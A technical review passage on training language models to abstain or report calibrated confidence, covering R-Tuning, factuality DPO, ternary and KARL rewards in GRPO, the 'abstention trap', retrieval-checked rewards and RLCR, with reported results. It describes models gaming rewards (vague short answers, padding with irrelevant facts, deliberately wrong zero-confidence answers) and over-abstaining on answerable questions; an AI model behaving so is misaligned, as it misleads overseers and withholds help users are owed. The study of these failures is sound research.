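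A high refusal rate can't rule out such shortcuts. After R-Tuning, models refused 87% to 99% of questions that rested on false premises, used invented concepts or had no answer, while the base models refused at most 28%. But refusal was the correct response to every question in these tests, so a model that declined anything unusual would have scored just as well.

The overall share of abstentions in the training data also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applied R-Tuning's rule, which replaces every wrong answer with "I don't know", to Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model that got 53% of a set of medical exam questions wrong. After fine-tuning, the model abstained in about 60% of its responses. The paper compared this with assigning "I don't know" to a random 30% of questions, then applied reinforcement learning after each method.

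On difficult mathematics problems, the model that started from R-Tuning's labels ended up answering 21% correctly and 34% incorrectly, while the one that started from random labels answered 35% correctly and 26% incorrectly. Random labels can't teach a model which questions to decline, so they probably helped by making abstention common enough for reinforcement learning to adjust. Jha and colleagues report that random labels also did better on the medical questions, but there they led to fewer right answers (39% against 47%) as well as fewer wrong ones (40% against 45%), and the test had only about 100 questions. The researchers suggest limiting abstentions to 20–30% of the fine-tuning data.

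Evidence that R-Tuning works on new subjects is mixed. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained on half of the subject areas in two datasets and tested on the other half. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons, including both with the largest model, and they concluded that refusal is a general skill. Ordinary fine-tuning did better in the other two, once by 3.5 points.

A newer result is less encouraging. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) graded 8,000 answers from Qwen3-14B to TriviaQA questions and used them to train a selector, a separate component that decides whether to release each answer. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector had higher coverage than a calibrated P(True) filter (30.9% versus 20.2%) and a lower error rate among released answers (14.5% versus 23.0%). On NQ-Open, another set of short factual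 questions, it again beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstains. The selector leaves the answering model unchanged, so this is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning a model to abstain. But it was trained on the same kind of graded samples that such fine-tuning uses, and that training did not prepare it for questions from a different source.

### Longer answers and factuality pairs

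A model may know only twenty of the thirty claims in a biography. Neither the full text nor "I don't know" is then a good fine-tuning target. Kang and colleagues point out that the ideal target would keep the claims the model knows and omit the rest, but writing such targets by hand for each model takes a lot of work.

Preference training needs only a judgement of which of two responses is more accurate. Katherine Tian and co-authors took this route in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) using direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the loss is

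loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference copy, β sets how strongly differences count, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If training starts from the reference copy, the loss begins at 0.69. It falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

*FLAME* (2024) builds the pairs from ten biographies of each person, written by the pretrained model and scored with FActScore, an automatic tool that checks individual claims. It takes the higher-scoring biography in each of the 45 possible pairs as the preferred response and discards ties. Because both responses come from the model itself, the pairs mostly avoid training it on facts it has never learned.

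*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that when responses are ranked by accuracy, a model trained with DPO can learn to write much shorter answers. This is because more accurate responses tend to be shorter, as they leave out false statements. Suppose one biography has 9 true claims out of 10 and another has 40 out of 50. The first is more accurate, at 90% against 80%, but the second has 31 more true claims and 9 more false ones. If each true claim earns one point, the longer biography scores higher unless each false claim subtracts more than about 3.4 points. Because of this effect on length, the developers kept only response pairs that met set conditions and dropped any prompt without such a pair, which left about 3,700 pairs.

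Another weakness is that ordinary DPO treats each response as a whole, so if the preferred biography contains two false sentences, training makes those more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence and learns only from the correct sentences of the preferred response and the incorrect ones of the rejected response. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each response in existing preference data as factual or not, then uses the labels to correct pairs in which people or automated judges chose the less accurate response.

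Schulman's mismatch can also affect reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to give 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so a claim is worth including if it is more than 60% likely to be true. One learned from graded GPT-3.5 responses, which included true statements about subjects unfamiliar to the reward model. It learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, whether or not they were true. The other learned from graded responses by its own base model, which were mostly false on unfamiliar subjects, so it gave such claims low scores.

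The share of true claims in biographies was 47% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised it to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a television puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog and its owner. The model trained with the second reward model described the show only as a series of short films with puppets.

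## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstaining over guessing

Reinforcement learning scores the responses a model gives during training, so it doesn't rely on abstention labels that go out of date as the model changes. Whether this teaches the model to abstain or to guess depends mostly on how the score for "I don't know" compares with the score for a wrong answer.

### Why ordinary rewards favor guessing

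The usual reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. As with right-or-wrong benchmarks, a guess never scores worse than an abstention and sometimes scores better. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models this way on 19,200 short factual questions from Natural Questions (NQ). With this training, Qwen2.5-7B went from abstaining on 32.5% of the test questions to abstaining on none. Its right answers rose from 23% to 37%, but its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63%.

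The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, also stopped abstaining, but its error rate fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. It had abstained on only 6% of questions before training, so few abstentions could become errors, and training made its answers more accurate. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) call the loss of abstention in reasoning-focused training a "hallucination tax" in their study, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

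Preference training can encourage guessing too. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) reports that the reward models it usually relies on give higher scores to confident answers. An honest "I don't know" can also look unhelpful next to a fluent guess.

Telling a trained model that wrong answers will be penalised does little to make it abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 of the leading models of the time on questions from mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. But the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

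### How GRPO compares responses

Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It judges each response against other responses to the same question:

1. The model samples a group of responses to one question.
2. A grader gives each response a reward r.
3. The software converts each reward into an advantage, (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
4. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones.

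Two methods keep the model from changing too fast. Clipping limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the model's probability distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference copy.

Suppose a group of eight responses contains two correct answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers. The table compares a right-or-wrong reward with a ternary reward, which has separate values for correct answers, abstentions and errors.

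| Response | Number | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.44 |
| Abstention | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.16 |
| Wrong | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.12 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages abstentions as strongly as errors. With the ternary reward, the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.78, so an abstention is slightly better than average and becomes more likely. If the group had three correct answers and two wrong ones, the mean would be +0.125 and each abstention would have an advantage of −0.16. The ternary reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those the model usually gets right.

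The difference is largest when no response is correct. With three abstentions and five wrong answers, a right-or-wrong reward gives all eight responses the same score, so the model learns nothing from the question. The ternary reward gives each abstention an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.77. But if all eight responses are abstentions, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero under either reward, so training can't reinforce an abstention that the model never samples.

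The reward for abstaining sets the confidence threshold. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, a for an abstention and −1 for an error, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. That exceeds a when

p > (1 + a)/2

The threshold is 50% at a = 0, 75% at a = 0.5 and 25% at a = −0.5. Under the earlier scoring rule, these thresholds correspond to error penalties of 1, 3 and 1/3.

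### What a ternary reward changes

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with accompanying web documents, and had a language model grade the answers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG questions with documents in the prompt. The abstention rates and scores are derived from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

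| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 15.3 | −50.9 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced 3.7 more right answers than the ternary reward, but also 20.1 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the ternary version is better when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.18 points. When a wrong answer loses 3 points, even the ternary version scores slightly worse than a model that never answers.

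The ternary model also gave more right answers than the untrained one, but only when it had the documents. Without them, its right answers on CRAG fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%, while its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%. Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell further, from 30.6% to 24.9%, and its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%.

Wei and colleagues argue that the model learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. It abstained on 84.5% of a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, although a model that always abstained would have done better on that subset. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not in the training data, is a better check. The ternary model abstained on only 2.7% of these problems and answered 84.6% correctly, up from 83.0% before training, while the R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3%.

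The ternary reward transferred less well to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. When Gao and colleagues trained the same Llama model with this reward on NQ, abstentions on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, and correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

Scoring fresh responses during training seems to matter too. Wei and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization. Training on response pairs collected in advance raised the score at L = 1 only from 5.3 to 6.8. Collecting new pairs between rounds raised it to 28.0 by the third round, but it fell to 19.0 in the fourth. GRPO reached 37.2. In another variant, the researchers labeled a question unknown if none of 256 samples taken before training was correct, and gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on it. This lowered the score to 32.7, probably because the labels did not change as the model learned.

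### Changing the reward for abstaining

If the threshold formula describes what models learn, raising the abstention reward should make them abstain more often by a predictable amount. Wei and colleagues tried three reward values on the same CRAG questions.

| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
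| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they judge balance by the score at L = 1, which has the same 50% threshold as a reward of 0. At L = 3, a reward of 0.5 does best, as the formula predicts. At L = 1/3, the formula predicts that −0.5 will do best, but a reward of 0 scores slightly higher, with 50.1 points to 48.7.

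The effect is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with the same three rewards, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

Jha and colleagues found much larger swings. They used GRPO to train two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with an added "I don't know" option, without first fine-tuning the models on abstention.

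| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

The top row is what the formula predicts. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model with a 25% threshold has no reason to abstain.

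Granite's jump to 78% abstention is probably related to its accuracy before training, which was 46.8%, just below the 50% threshold. A model that can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones scores best by abstaining on everything when its average accuracy is below the threshold. Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds, so abstaining on everything would have scored worse than answering everything. Jha and colleagues credit the larger model with better internal calibration, which may also have helped. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

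The same method did not teach Granite to abstain on competition mathematics problems. Before training, the model had abstained on 0.03% of the problems, so almost no group contained an abstention to reinforce. After training, it answered every problem, and the share it answered correctly rose from 46% to 66%.

Fine-tuning first on R-Tuning's labels produced the opposite problem. On mathematics, abstentions rose from 5% at an abstention reward of −0.95 to 44% at −0.5, 81% at −0.25 and 96% at 0. On the medical questions, after the same kind of fine-tuning, abstentions stayed between 4% and 8% for every reward from −0.5 to 0.1. A developer therefore can't choose the reward from the formula alone and has to measure how each setting affects a particular model.

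### Larger penalties for errors

Another way to raise the threshold is to keep the reward for abstaining at 0 and increase the penalty for errors. Mohamadi and colleagues call this Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who from their statements. These puzzles work well for this training because software can check every answer exactly and the difficulty is easy to control.

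With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. These models abstained on about 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell easy puzzles from hard ones. With a penalty of 10, errors fell below 1%. With a penalty of 20, where the threshold is 95%, the model abstained on every puzzle.

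The model with a penalty of 10 nearly did the same. After about 80 training steps, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on 10% of them, while still declining over 95% of the hard ones. A developer who had stopped the run at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. When trained with no penalty for errors, the model got 88.6% of problems right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 almost halved the errors, to 6.25%, and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems, which left about 63% right. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses 10, the three models score −25, 25 and 35 per 100 problems, so the most cautious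 model does best despite giving fewer right answers. The model trained with the matching penalty scored best at three of the five penalties tested, and results were close at the other two.

Each of these models has a fixed level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for separately trained models.

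Separate models can be combined in a cascade, which queries the most cautious model first and passes the question to a less cautious one whenever a model abstains. On MATH, a cascade of all five models got 90.0% of problems right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. Taking the most common answer from 16 samples of the model trained with no penalty for wrong answers got 91.1% right, but took about ten times as many queries. The last model in the cascade has no incentive to abstain, so the full cascade got the other 10% of problems wrong. Leaving out that model reduced wrong answers to 6.9% and right answers to 88.5%.

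### The abstention trap

Total abstention, as happened with the penalty of 20, is a known failure of ternary rewards. Gao and colleagues call it the "abstention trap" and looked for its cause in the groups of responses that GRPO samples. Early in training, most groups that mixed abstentions with other responses contained no correct answers. In such a group, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever its reward is higher than that of an error. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find correct answers. In their run with the smallest batches, of 64 questions each, Llama-3.1-8B quickly reached 100% abstention. All responses in a group then received the same reward, so learning stopped.

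*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why the KL penalty may not stop a model from abstaining almost every time. In its analysis, a model first chooses whether to answer, and answers with probability g. The training signal on that choice contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The KL penalty's pull back towards the original model contains the same factor, so once a model has nearly stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty does much to bring it back.

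The collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, abstention must be a separate response the model can choose, and the decisions on different questions must depend on a shared, limited signal. Because the signal is shared, penalties on questions the model gets wrong also discourage it from answering questions it gets right. A model that could adjust each decision independently would settle close to the correct threshold.

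Collapse is also easy to miss on a training chart, because the average reward rises from a negative value to 0 as a model that answered too much stops answering altogether. The proof does not cover ordinary transformers in general, but Che and colleagues also saw the effect in language models, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions they could still solve. In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters later began to answer again.

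GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another problem, because it can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 20, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor. A right answer in its place would have an advantage of +2.65. Once answers become rare, training therefore acts as if the penalty were 1, with a confidence threshold of 50% for answering, whatever penalty the developer chose. Variants that subtract the mean but skip the division avoid this, and Mohamadi and colleagues used one, Dr. GRPO. Che and colleagues prefer to train the model to state its confidence with every answer and to decide afterwards whether it should abstain.

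Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, sets rewards separately for each group of responses. If at least one response is right, the model evidently can answer the question, so right answers earn +1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. The group of eight in the earlier example has two right answers, so KARL would discourage its abstentions.

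In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, which gives no advantage to abstentions in groups without a right answer. This lets the model improve its answers before it learns caution. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ, with scores calculated from the published shares.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
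|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL produces more right answers than the fixed ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, KARL scores higher only when the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the limit is about 0.75 points, because KARL produced 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong answers, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% for the ternary reward.

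Gao and colleagues report a clear win for KARL on both models because they use a different measure, (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T, where T is the share of right answers, U the share of abstentions and F the share of wrong answers. A model that always abstains scores 0, while one that answers everything and is right 10% of the time scores 0.1. The measure therefore suits applications where a wrong answer does little harm.

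KARL's reward has the same bias. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight are all answers, each with probability p of being right. An abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁷. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when p > (1 − p)⁷, which is true when p is above about 20%. The threshold rises as abstentions become more common and reaches 50% when only one of the other seven responses is an answer. A developer who needs a 90% threshold can't get it by adjusting this reward's settings.

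KARL preserved accuracy better than the fixed ternary reward on new subjects. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Llama answered 55.8% of questions correctly before training, 57.7% after KARL and 39.0% after training with the ternary reward. Wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% with KARL and to 4.0% with the ternary reward.

### Checking answers against retrieved text

All these rewards need a short answer that a grader can compare with a reference, which rules out biographies and explanations. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead grade responses against web documents. They took training prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt in advance. During training, a search program picks the passages closest to the model's response, and a second language model checks whether the response contradicts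 them. The reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, is 1 if the second model finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any.

Although the reward has only two values, it differs from the right-or-wrong reward because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns 1, the same as a correct answer. By the reward alone, the model should always abstain, since even a 99% chance of being right is worse than a certain 1. The KL penalty is what keeps it answering. In theory, the best response distribution under both is

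π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model, r the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. When β is small, this removes wrong answers and keeps the original ratio of right answers to abstentions. If the original model gives 80% right answers, 15% wrong ones and 5% abstentions on an easy question, the remaining responses are 94% right answers and 6% abstentions. On a hard question with 2% right, 93% wrong and 5% abstentions, they are 29% right answers and 71% abstentions. Actual training only approximates this, but it shows how a model can learn selective abstention from a reward that never favors a right answer over "I don't know".

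Chen and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. After training, the share of false claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped false claims.

The researchers also trained the model using VeriScore as the reward, which measures the share of claims in a response that the evidence supports. This reduced false claims in biographies to 51.7%, but the responses became less useful. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended responses, the win rate fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, while with the binary reward it was 53.9%. The model could raise its VeriScore by adding true but irrelevant facts or making vague statements that are hard to get wrong.

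On short questions, the prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know". PopQA contains questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and GPQA is a graduate-level, multiple-choice science test. Some of the shares below are calculated from the published error rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

| Qwen3-8B, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
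| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

On PopQA, the model gave about two fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was about the same as before (20.6% against 20.2%), so it had not lost the knowledge. But it was right on only 40% of the questions it attempted, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score below a model that never answers.

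Relying on the KL penalty is also a weakness. In one experiment with a coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses, because a response with few claims contains little that can be contradicted. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the model's score fell by more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability.

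### What each method needs

The methods differ in the data, the grader and the starting model they require.

| | Fixed ternary reward | KARL | Binary retrieval-augmented reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | Short answers with a reference | Short answers with a reference | Short or long answers with relevant documents |
| Grader's task | Tell right answers, errors and abstentions apart | The same | Find contradictions with the documents |
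| What controls caution | Abstention reward or error penalty | Whether any response in the group is right | KL penalty |
| Abstentions before training | Needed | Needed | Needed |

A grader that misses right answers makes a model too cautious. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but the grader accepts only 60% of its right answers, perhaps because the others are worded differently. The model then appears to be right 42% of the time, and a ternary reward with a 50% threshold trains it to abstain. This may have happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with fixed rules. On CRAG, the resulting model answered almost no questions correctly, answered 3.6% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest.

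Checking for contradictions tends to make the opposite error, accepting false claims. If the documents don't mention a claim, the grader finds no contradiction, so an invented detail about an obscure person can earn the full reward. The method therefore depends on documents that cover what the model is likely to write. Chen and colleagues discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three pages.

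All three need the model to abstain sometimes at the start of training. Gao and colleagues showed this by giving KARL's first stage only right-or-wrong rewards. The model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not reverse this because no group contained an abstention to reward. The final model gave 44.5% wrong answers and never abstained. A prompt that permits "I don't know" may produce enough abstentions. Where it doesn't, as with Granite on mathematics, fine-tuning the model on some abstentions first can supply them.

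## Training stated confidence and thresholds set in the prompt

A fixed ternary reward teaches a model a single confidence threshold for answering. If training deducts 3 points for an error, the model learns to answer when it is more than 75% sure, and it will apply roughly that threshold to both a pub quiz question and a question about a drug dose. Mohamadi and colleagues avoided this by training a separate model for each penalty, which multiplies the amount of training needed.

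A single model can serve users who face different penalties for wrong answers if it gives the probability that its answer is right and lets them decide whether to use it. Alternatively, the prompt can include a confidence threshold that the model uses to decide whether to answer.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A model will learn to state honest probabilities only if doing so earns the highest reward. A scoring rule is a formula that compares a stated probability q with the outcome c, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rule is proper if no q has a better expected score than the true probability p, and strictly proper if every other q has a worse one.

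Some natural rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between q and c, and an answer has a 70% chance of being right. An honest report of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Claiming 100% has an expected penalty of 0.30, so this rule would train the model to overstate its confidence.

The Brier score avoids the problem by squaring the gap. Its expected value is

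p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's report affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. In the example, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

### The RLCR reward

The Brier score alone is a poor reward for a model that also chooses its answer. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out this risk in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer:

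reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². The expected reward is therefore

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. An answer A with a 70% chance of being right therefore earns 0.49 on average, and an answer B with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Claiming 100% confidence in A lowers its average reward to 0.40. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy for honesty. An answer given with 0% confidence always earns 0, the same as abstaining under a ternary reward.

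With other proper scoring rules, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrong. If q is the model's stated confidence, the logarithmic score penalizes a right answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q). When a correct answer also earns one point, an honest report with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 50%, that is −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The deliberate error earns more whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the scoring rule has to be bounded, so that a large enough reward for correctness can always outweigh it; for the Brier score, one point is enough.

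### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack evidence. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1.

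The table compares a model trained with RLCR to one trained with a right-or-wrong reward, with the latter used alone and paired with a second language model trained to predict whether its answers are right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
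|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Its advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones is less clear there. The answer probabilities of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward were badly calibrated, but their AUROC was 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. A developer could have done about as well by using held-out HotpotQA questions to set a threshold on those probabilities. On the other datasets, the AUROC of the answer probabilities fell to 0.60, while RLCR's was 0.68.

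Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the other model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model trained on mathematics with RLCR was about as accurate as one trained with the right-or-wrong reward (72.7% against 72.9%), and its calibration error was 0.10 rather than 0.26. Fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR improved calibration further. But it lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

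A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. When the model gave several different answers to one question from these datasets, its confidences in them sometimes added up to more than 100%, even though only one answer could be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### One reward for every threshold

The RLCR reward also has a direct link to abstention. Suppose software releases an answer only when the stated confidence q is at least t. Score a right answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, which is the usual penalty rule multiplied by 1 − t. The software releases the answer at every threshold from 0 to q, so the total over all thresholds is

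∫₀^q (c − t) dt = cq − q²/2

Twice this is 2cq − q², which equals the RLCR reward, c − (q − c)², because c is either 0 or 1. Training with that reward therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once, weighted equally.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward by averaging over thresholds and used it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after training with a right-or-wrong reward and 0.71 for GPT-5. Its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after training with the right-or-wrong reward.

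The skill partly carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill independent of factual knowledge, and note that the small model's calibration error on these questions, 0.46, was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. Both errors are large. The trained model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and an error of 0.46 means its confidence was still far too high.

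They also tried a measure of confidence that the model doesn't have to state. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the critic's prediction at the end of a response estimates the chance that the answer is right. This estimate had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.06, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.67, so it transferred less well than stated confidence.

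### Explicit Risk Thresholding

Wu and colleagues had first tried putting the threshold in the prompt, a method they call Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded t. They also stated the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), in the prompt and applied it in the reward.

The trained model abstained at about the same rate whatever threshold the prompt gave. It abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and was overconfident at the strictest threshold. Wu and colleagues attributed these results to the random thresholds, which they said made training too noisy.

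Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with varying penalties, and it also responded only weakly to a penalty in its prompt. It did slightly worse than a model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the penalties they sampled. They suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training, and that a single model may lack the capacity to learn every attitude to risk.

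### How the threshold gets lost

He, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the training method was at fault. Explicit Risk Thresholding used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. In any group with only two kinds of response, this division cancels the size of the penalty, as it does with fixed penalties.

The direction of the update doesn't indicate the threshold either, because abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer at any threshold above 0, and a right answer scores higher than abstaining at any threshold. Only the size of the penalty determines how to weigh the risk of a wrong answer against the chance of a right one.

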